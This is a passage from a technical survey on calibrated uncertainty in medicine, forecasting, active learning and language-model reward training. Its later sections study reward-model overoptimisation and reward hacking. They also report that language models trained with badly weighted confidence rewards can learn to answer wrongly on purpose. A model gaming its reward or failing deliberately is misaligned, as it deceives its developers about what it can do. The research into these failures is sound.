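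Kiyani and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse Calibration, also uses these utilities to choose the sets. It allows a higher chance of missing the true label for patients where a larger set would force a much worse action, and a lower chance for others. A conformal step on held-out cases keeps average coverage at the target.

In the X-ray test, maximising expected utility with calibrated probabilities led to no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The cautious method with α = 0.02 reduced this to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the cautious method recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked and lowered average utility by 15%.

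The size of the X-ray improvement depends on the utilities in the table. Between "normal" and "COVID-19", more tests have a higher expected utility than no action only when the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 43%, because an unnecessary test loses 6 points and a missed case only 8. If a missed case scored −50 instead of 0, the threshold would be 9%, and a doctor who maximised expected utility would also order many more tests. The apparent need for caution may therefore come partly from setting the penalty for a missed case too low. Like other conformal guarantees, this one can fail after a shift in the data.

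### The cost of declining to answer

A model can also abstain, which has its own loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top label is exactly what is needed for a simple choice between answering and abstaining. In this choice, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and "I don't know" has a loss of β. The best rule is to answer when confidence is above 1 − β, so with β = 0.2 the model should answer when it is more than 80% confident. If the model is overconfident, and the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, each of those answers has an expected loss of 0.30, while abstaining would have had a loss of 0.20.

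Suppose the doctor with costs of 1 and 19 can also refer a case, at a cost of 0.5, to a specialist who always decides correctly. For a patient with risk p, referral is better than waiting when 19p is more than 0.5, and better than treating when 1 − p is more than 0.5. The doctor should therefore refer patients with risks between 2.6% and 50%. Patients with a stated risk of 3% and a true rate of 8% would be referred, which reduces their expected loss from 1.52 to 0.5. If the model had stated 1%, the doctor would not have referred them, and their expected loss would have remained 1.52.

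If review carries a loss of 0.95 or more, the doctor should never refer anyone, because even at the threshold a direct decision has an expected loss of 0.95. The loss assigned to review should include delays and the specialist's own errors, and it rises when there are more referrals than specialists can handle. A method such as weighted conformal prediction may be statistically justified in abstaining on nearly every unfamiliar case, but the user still bears the loss from making all those decisions some other way.

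### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

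The alerts were therefore right for 843 patients and wrong for 6,128. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, their net benefit is 0.014, compared with 0.017 for alerting on every patient. At this cut-off, the model is better than both alerting on everyone and alerting on no one only if a miss is between about 7 and 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. Even this range overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors were already treating most of the patients it correctly flagged, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time.

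Epic had reported better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's investigators said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the investigator considered imprecise. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 adults, in which some of the information the model used became available only after doctors already suspected sepsis, so a model can score well without giving doctors new information.

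Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. These figures leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

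A hospital still cannot put the scores straight into the threshold rule. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 and another needed 37, even after local retraining. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Across the 198,494 hospital visits they studied, the calibration error was 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition of sepsis, which is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis (1.2% to 2.9%). A hospital therefore has to work out locally what risk each score represents.

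The measured value of an alert also depends on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alert, the average alert is worth acting on by the first count but not by the second. The second count may be too harsh, since a doctor who has just examined a patient can dismiss a repeated alert with little effort.

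Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to save staff time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after one went off, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

### What people do with stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated probability helps only if people respond to it sensibly. They can follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. In a controlled study reported in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave 272 participants information about an AI system's performance in one of five forms. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Information about how well the system had done on similar past cases did improve them, especially when the system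 was confident but wrong.

This result is plausible because a doctor cannot tell from an overall figure which cases to doubt. But the remedy requires past cases with known outcomes that resemble the current one, and these are scarcest for unusual patients. The participants also made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better, so asking users whether an explanation helped may be a poor way to test it. A single study of this size cannot establish how doctors would behave in a busy hospital.

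Researchers disagree about whether patients should see an uncertainty interval around their predicted risk. Riley and colleagues argue that every clinical model should provide one, partly because patient groups asked for it. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival. The member said that knowing how uncertain that figure was might have led to different treatment, and that telling patients about this uncertainty was "ethically mandatory". The member also accepted that some patients would not want to know, and that the interval might not matter when only one treatment is available.

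Critics reply that a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty. A doctor can say that 30 of 100 similar patients would die within five years, without knowing whether this patient will be among them. An interval around the 30% adds a second kind of uncertainty that many people find hard to understand. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution, because this uncertainty can be distressing and nobody has established the best way to communicate it. Riley and colleagues agree that doctors should not show intervals to every patient by default.

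The evidence on both sides is mostly about what people want or fear, and does not show whether patients who see intervals make better choices. The expected-loss argument suggests that an interval is most useful when the patient can act on it, such as by having another test. Its meaning also depends on the level of risk at which the patient would choose to act. For a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval of 0.1% to 10%, Riley and colleagues suggest that an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more information.

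An interval can also give false reassurance. Riley and colleagues show results for a breast cancer model tested on new patients. Among those the model gave a 20% risk of recurrence, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, entirely above the model's estimate. An interval based only on the original training data could have been narrow and still missed the true risk. Such an interval would have supported the wrong decision for a patient who would accept further treatment only at a risk of 25% or more.

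## Forecasting when the future differs from the record

Forecasting combines the problems of small samples and distribution shift. A hospital that wants to predict next winter's demand for beds may have 1,000 days of records, but they include at most three winters. Successive days also resemble each other. If the correlation between one day and the next is ρ, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the average of n days is only as precise as the average of about

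n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 days are worth about 53.

The process being forecast also changes while the records accumulate. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (2021) points out that in an epidemic, the spread of the disease changes policy and behaviour, which then change how it spreads. A forecast can also affect the spread if people act on it.

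### Testing on later periods

Randomly splitting the records into training and test days makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose demand for beds follows a random walk, changing each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 bed. If the split puts a Wednesday in the test set and the days on either side in the training set, the model can average the Tuesday and the Thursday, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.71 beds. A forecast made a week ahead has no later day to use, and its error has a standard deviation of √7, or 2.6 beds. Intervals that covered 95% of the test days would cover about 40% of the outcomes a week ahead.

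A fairer test repeats what the forecaster will have to do:

1. Fit the model to everything known by the end of June.
2. Forecast July, and record the errors and whether the intervals contained the outcomes.
3. Add July to the training data, refit the model and forecast August.
4. Continue to the end of the record, and report each period separately as well as the average.

The condition "known by the end of June" excludes the 30-day readmissions of patients discharged in late June and any corrections made to the figures in July. The developer must also decide how far back the training data should go. Older records make the estimates steadier but may describe conditions that no longer apply.

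Even this test uses only one history. Two years of daily forecasts that include two epidemic waves provide hundreds of errors, but only two examples of how well the model forecasts a wave.

### Pretrained models and the date of the test

A model pretrained on many time series can forecast a new one from a short recent history, much as a prior-data fitted network predicts from a small table. A language model can also give a probability for a future event. Both are hard to test because their training data may include the test period. If someone asks a language model in 2026 to "forecast" an election from 2024, it may recall the result, and its high confidence will look well calibrated.

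A fair test therefore uses only outcomes that occurred after training ended, including any fine-tuning. If the model can search the web, it should see only pages published before the forecast date. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models on storms that occurred after the models' training data ended. They used storms from 2021 to 2023 to test a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast trained on data up to 2018, and storms from 2025 to test a version fine-tuned on newer data.

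Calibration on events also takes many resolved questions, and questions often share a cause. Suppose a language model gives an 80% chance to each of 200 events, in ten groups of 20 that each concern one conflict or one market. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 questions carry as much information as

200/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent ones. The standard error of the observed frequency is then 7 percentage points instead of 3, so any result from about 66% to 94% is compatible with perfect calibration. The same applies to a time-series model tested on the sales of 1,000 shops in one month, because a holiday or a heatwave affects them all.

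### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction assumes exchangeable cases, which a changing series does not provide. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep its list of past errors but adjust the target after every outcome. Let α be the miss rate the user wants, and αₜ the one that sets the interval at step t. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

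where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a hit raises the target by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045. A lower target selects a larger error from the list, which makes the next interval wider.

Suppose a ward's past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 beds, and demand then becomes harder to predict.

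| Day | Target miss rate αₜ | Interval | Actual error | Result | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ± 4.9 beds | 2 | Hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | ± 4.9 beds | 6 | Miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | ± 5.6 beds | 7 | Miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | ± 7.3 beds | 5 | Hit | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | ± 7.0 beds | 6 | Hit | 0.025 |

A fixed interval of ± 4.9 beds would have missed on four of the five days.

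The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

share of misses − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT)

The target cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the method gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the target rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the target falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the share of misses differs from α by at most

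(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

This shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the data do.

The bound is loose over realistic periods. With the γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments and a 10% target miss rate, the bound is 181/T, which still permits a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 forecasts. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 18,000 forecasts, or more than 70 years of trading days. Typical results are much better than this worst case, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) rightly calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. For example, a method that kept repeating nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one would satisfy it.

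The method also lags after a sudden change, because it detects the change only through misses. If the ward's errors double in size overnight and the list of past errors stays the same, the miss rate jumps from 10% to 41%. With γ = 0.005, it takes roughly 85 forecasts to bring the rate below 20%. A step ten times as large would take about nine forecasts, but then a few unlucky misses in stable periods can push the target below zero and make the interval infinite. The lag is longer if outcomes arrive late, a problem Gibbs and Candès leave open.

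They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting a standard financial model to the latest 1,250 trading days at each step. Intervals with a fixed target clearly failed for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive target, coverage strayed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a failure lasting a few weeks would hardly show.

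Dividing each error by the predicted volatility also kept coverage much steadier than using raw errors, probably because relative errors change less when a market becomes turbulent. The adaptive target works best when it has to adjust for only a small remaining change.

### What the COVID-19 forecasts achieved

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected forecasts from dozens of teams before the outcomes were known. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models that predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. Their main measure, the weighted interval score, combines the error of the median forecast with scores for prediction intervals at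 several levels. The table gives this score relative to a baseline that predicts no change from the latest week. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast of deaths | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of all eligible models | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| No-change baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
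| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The central predictions of USC-SI_kJalpha were accurate enough to beat the baseline even though its 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes.

The combined forecast was the best single choice for a health agency. It beat the baseline in every location and ranked in the top half of the models for more than three quarters of its predictions, although it ranked first less often than any other model. Combining models mainly protected users from relying on one that was about to fail.

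Its average coverage was 90%, but results were much worse when deaths were changing quickly. The models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they covered at least 95% but were very wide.

Reported cases were harder to predict. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered fewer than half of the outcomes in US states and territories, even one week ahead. For nearly all teams, coverage was highest between waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, made as the Omicron variant spread, case counts in most locations fell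 outside the intervals at every horizon.

When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams. It predicted a flat line, which was wrong in those phases, so its only advantage was its wider intervals. One team's forecasts, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at national, state and county level, but the team stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

The combination may have remained overconfident partly because, for cases, the Hub took the median of the models' limits at each probability level. Suppose three models give 95% intervals of 900–1,100, 1,900–2,100 and 2,900–3,100 cases. The median limits are 1,900 and 2,100, so the combined interval is as narrow as each of the three, although the models' forecasts differ by up to 2,000 cases. Averaging the three probability distributions would give an interval from about 900 to 3,100. The median does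 protect against one absurd forecast, and a version that weighted models by past performance did no better.

Forecasters could use rising cases to anticipate rising deaths, but the standard public-health data gave them no clear early sign that cases would rise. A better method of setting intervals would not have supplied that sign, though wider intervals would have reflected the uncertainty caused by its absence.

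Evaluators should not judge models by turning points alone. Cramer and colleagues warn that a test limited to dramatic changes, chosen after they happened, may give a good score to a model that always predicts them.

### How learned weather models represent uncertainty

Physical weather ensembles vary the starting conditions of a simulation. Learned models replace the simulation with a neural network and need another source of variation. GenCast starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a possible future state of the atmosphere. FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, combines four separately trained networks and perturbs each with random noise to produce multiple forecasts. Differences between the four networks reflect epistemic uncertainty, as in a deep ensemble, while the noise can also represent the atmosphere's own unpredictability.

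Training teaches FGN how large the variation should be. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ of an outcome y, an unbiased version of the continuous ranked probability score is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

If the wind speed turns out to be 30 metres per second, two identical forecasts of 28 score 2, while forecasts of 28 and 32 score 0. The first part of the score penalises error and the second rewards spread. Over many cases, the score is lowest on average when the forecasts vary as much as the real outcomes do.

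This score treats each place and each variable separately. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for DeepMind's cyclone model worried that such an ensemble could be well calibrated at every point and still combine the points into unrealistic weather. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether stronger storms had lower central pressure in FGN's forecasts, as they should. Storm strength and central pressure had a rank correlation of −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

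Calibration is less settled. A common check is whether the ratio of an ensemble's spread to the typical error of its mean is about 1. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) found that, for weather in general, FGN's ratio was close to 1 at all lead times. Chalumeau and colleagues looked at the areas around tropical cyclones in 2025, using 49 forecasts from each model. If an ensemble of that size is calibrated, the true wind speed should fall outside the whole range of forecasts 4% of the time. For both FGN and GenCast, it fell outside the range too often at intermediate lead times, and so did the maximum wind over the whole forecast period. Their ensembles had too little spread, and their winds were too weak. The European physics-based ensemble had too much spread.

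Yet FGN located the storms better than the physical ensemble did. Its probability density at the storm's true position was higher for about 90% of the 41 storms compared. The comparison left out storms that too few forecasts had detected, and it included no periods without a cyclone, so it does not test how often the models predict storms that never form.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

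Tropical cyclones make up a tiny part of the record, and the strongest are rarer still. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model could extrapolate to the strongest storms. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an earlier model that gives a single forecast, on data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested them on category 5 storms, the strongest class.

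This version forecast everyday global weather about as accurately as one trained on the full record, but it could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. When the group removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it had applied something it learned from strong storms elsewhere. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

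Learned models can also be less accurate for cyclones that move unusually, not just for unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but worse for rare sudden turns.

FGN's success in 2025 is compatible with these results because its training data included many strong storms. That success shows how well a model can forecast rare events that resemble past ones.

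### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

DeepMind's cyclone model builds on FGN and is also trained on historical records of storms' positions and strength. The US National Hurricane Center began using it in 2025. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

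That figure comes from DeepMind's own paper, but results from live forecasts support it. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports forecast errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track errors were smaller than those of every other publicly available model compared, and up to 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts at five days. This was the second year in a row that the model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases was the most accurate for strength.

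Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

These results are evidence of accuracy, but average track errors cannot show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. The model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, which makes small probabilities easier to calculate but does not correct an ensemble with too little spread. Some evidence on probabilities for storm strength is encouraging. A second referee in the *Peer Review File* independently evaluated the live forecasts and found them better than existing models at predicting strength and rapid strengthening. However, a better probabilistic score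 can come more from accuracy than from calibration, as the COVID-19 forecasts showed.

Forecasters also complain that models' forecasts change sharply from one run to the next. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections, and Lowry describes how DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell at first shifted erratically, although its errors were the smallest of any model's. New observations can justify a large revision. But if a shift to the east were usually followed by a shift back to the west, the latest run would be giving too much weight to the newest data, and averaging it with earlier runs would improve the forecast. The center's forecasters make a similar adjustment by hand. They accept slightly less accuracy in return for steadier forecasts, because officials can't easily reverse an evacuation every six hours.

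## Learning guided by a model's own uncertainty

Uncertainty estimates can also determine which data a model learns from next. When a forecast is wrong, the real outcome eventually reveals the error. But when a model's data are chosen this way, a wrong uncertainty estimate can exclude the data that would correct it.

### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, developers have a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and they use the model to choose which to label next. Simeone and Romano describe the Bayesian rule as picking the case with the highest mutual information. Suppose two equally plausible models give one patient risks of 90% and 10%, and both give another patient 50%. The average prediction is 50% for each patient, so a rule based on total entropy would rank them equally. Mutual information is higher for the first patient, because that patient's outcome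 will make one model nine times as plausible as the other, while the second patient's outcome will not help to choose between them.

Disagreement between models is a poor guide to which records to label when the first labels are few. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a rare condition, the first 20 labelled records include none of them, and every plausible model judges risk by age alone. The models then agree about the rare patients, perhaps wrongly, so the developers never label them. A random choice of 50 patients would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time.

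*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a case from 2022 in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble to choose which pairs of texts people should compare. The ensemble's choices worked no better than random ones, and its epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

Selection also creates a distribution shift, because the labelled cases are not typical of the pool. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of borderline patients, who make up a tenth of the pool, and 5% of the rest. Its true error rate is 7.5%, but a test on the borderline patients selected for labelling would give 30%. Importance weights can correct this if every patient had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but not if the rule always takes the top-ranked cases, because the others then had no chance. A simple precaution is to choose some cases at random and keep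 them for calibration and testing.

Bayesian optimisation uses uncertainty to search for the best option, such as the temperature that gives a chemical reaction its highest yield. A common rule is to try the option with the largest value of

predicted mean + κ × standard deviation

where κ sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose a familiar temperature has a predicted yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an untried one has 60% with a standard deviation of 8. With κ = 2, the values are 74 and 76, so the chemist tries the new temperature. If the model understates the second standard deviation as 3, the value drops to 66 and the chemist stays with the familiar temperature, even if the new one would really yield 80%. A Gaussian process with too long a length-scale makes this kind of mistake.

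When a model overestimates its uncertainty, researchers run an extra experiment, and the result corrects the model. The error can persist when the model underestimates its uncertainty, because nobody runs the experiment that would correct it.

### Training on the model's own answers

Self-training needs no new labels from people. The model predicts the unlabelled cases, and the developers treat its most confident predictions as true labels and retrain it on the larger set. This can help when cases form natural clusters and each cluster mostly has one outcome. A few true labels are then enough to identify the main outcome in each cluster, and the adopted labels help the retrained model locate the boundaries between clusters.

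Suppose the developers have 200 correct labels and add 1,000 of the model's own predictions as labels. The model is 95% confident in each prediction, but only 80% of them are right.

| | If 95% were correct | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 1,000 adopted | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong labels in the new training set of 1,200 | 4% | 17% |

Overconfidence has added 150 errors per thousand. These are the first model's own mistakes, so they tend to follow a pattern, such as labelling every patient with a certain condition as low-risk, and the next model can learn that pattern as easily as a true one. It might average out random errors, because most labels for similar cases would still be right.

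The second round also raises confidence without any new evidence about outcomes, because rounding 95% up to a certain "yes" pushes the prediction higher. If the developers used the model's own probability as the target, the log loss would be lowest at that same probability, so training on it would not push the prediction either way. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) includes language-model methods that similarly use a model's own confidence as a training signal. These methods can reinforce an error that the model makes consistently.

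Checking a random sample of the adopted labels by hand takes little work and helps catch overconfidence. Among 100 labels to which the model assigned 95% confidence, about five should be wrong. Finding 20 wrong would be a clear reason to stop adopting the model's labels.

### Learning to act from fixed data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible. Sometimes the policy must learn from old records alone because trying new actions would be dangerous. For example, a hospital could use records of past treatments to train a model of how patients respond, then search for a better treatment plan in simulation. The search will tend to find plans whose benefits the model overestimates, often ones that no doctor has tried.

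Bayesian optimisation adds a bonus for uncertainty because an experiment will reveal any mistake. With fixed data there is no such experiment, so researchers subtract a penalty instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form for an action a in state s:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020), an influential early version, has a guarantee that holds only if u is an upper bound on the model's real error. In that case, the penalised total reward is a lower bound on what the policy will achieve, and the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small.

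Suppose plan A has a predicted total of 10 and a total penalty of 1, while plan B has a predicted total of 14 and a total penalty of 6. Plan A is worth at least 9 and plan B at least 8, so the method chooses A. But if the model understates its uncertainty and B's penalty is only 2, B appears to be worth at least 12, so the method chooses B instead.

In practice, nobody can calculate a true bound for a neural network. The textbook describes u as the disagreement within an ensemble, but *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original experiments used only an aleatoric measure, the largest noise level predicted by any network in the ensemble. Neither measure is guaranteed to be large where the model is wrong.

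The penalty can also make policies too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records include expert decisions. Still, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a version of the penalty to train policies for real robots.

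### Reward models and the answers they have not seen

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The first answer's score minus the second's gives the log-odds that people prefer the first. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, or use best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

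Either way, the answers become less like those that people compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons like those in their training data, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the differences between the reward models' scores.

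Disagreement among reward models can serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose one answer gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and another gets 2.5 from every model. The mean favours the first answer, 3 to 2.5. But the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty lowers its score to 1, while the second answer stays at 2.5 and wins. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward, −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over plausible rewards r. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is again a variance penalty.

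Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final result by about 70% over single reward models, and the two cautious rules prevented the decline that otherwise occurred as n grew. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

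Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, were less optimistic. On summaries, output produced using an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the original language model's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for an average single reward model. But some faults survived because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the language model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy.

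Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot detect such shared errors from an ensemble's scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for a better answer that the judges rate correctly. Averaging the scores does not cancel the shared part of the errors. If the variance of that part rises from 0.5 to 2, the variance of the judges' average error also rises by 1.5, but their expected disagreement stays the same.

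Searching through more answers makes this overestimate worse. If errors average zero and have roughly normal tails, the expected overestimate of the winning answer is at most √(2v ln K), where K is the number of answers and v is the variance of the average error (or a bound used in its place). With v = 1, the limit is 2.1 for ten answers and 4.3 for 10,000. The search therefore needs independent checks of quality as well as more judges.

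Another approach measures how unusual an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal values on typical answers. Its error tends to be larger on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows accuracy when a small language model generates 512 answers to each question. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

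| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on the two unfamiliar sets. The penalty helped there, but partly because the reward model was so poor. A penalty on unusual answers could also reject an answer that is unusual because it is better.

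It remains unclear which uncertainty estimate is best for reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, dropout sampling and a Bayesian method, and none was consistently best. Model size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying network fixed did much better if that network had already been trained on preferences. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which estimates would stay reliable as training changes the model's answers.

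### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can check some answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, without a learned reward model. The usual reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

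Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. For a stated confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². This increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 95% gives −0.33.

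If the penalty is too large, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. With a weight of k on the Brier term, a model that has probability p of being correct and honestly reports it has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). If k = 2 and p = 0.4, this is −0.08, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, proved that the Brier reward avoids this problem only up to k = 1. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to fail on purpose on some questions in practical datasets. Adding log loss to the reward is also unsafe.

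Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to a quiz from Adam Kalai and colleagues that penalizes wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Adding up the scores over all thresholds t below the stated confidence, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

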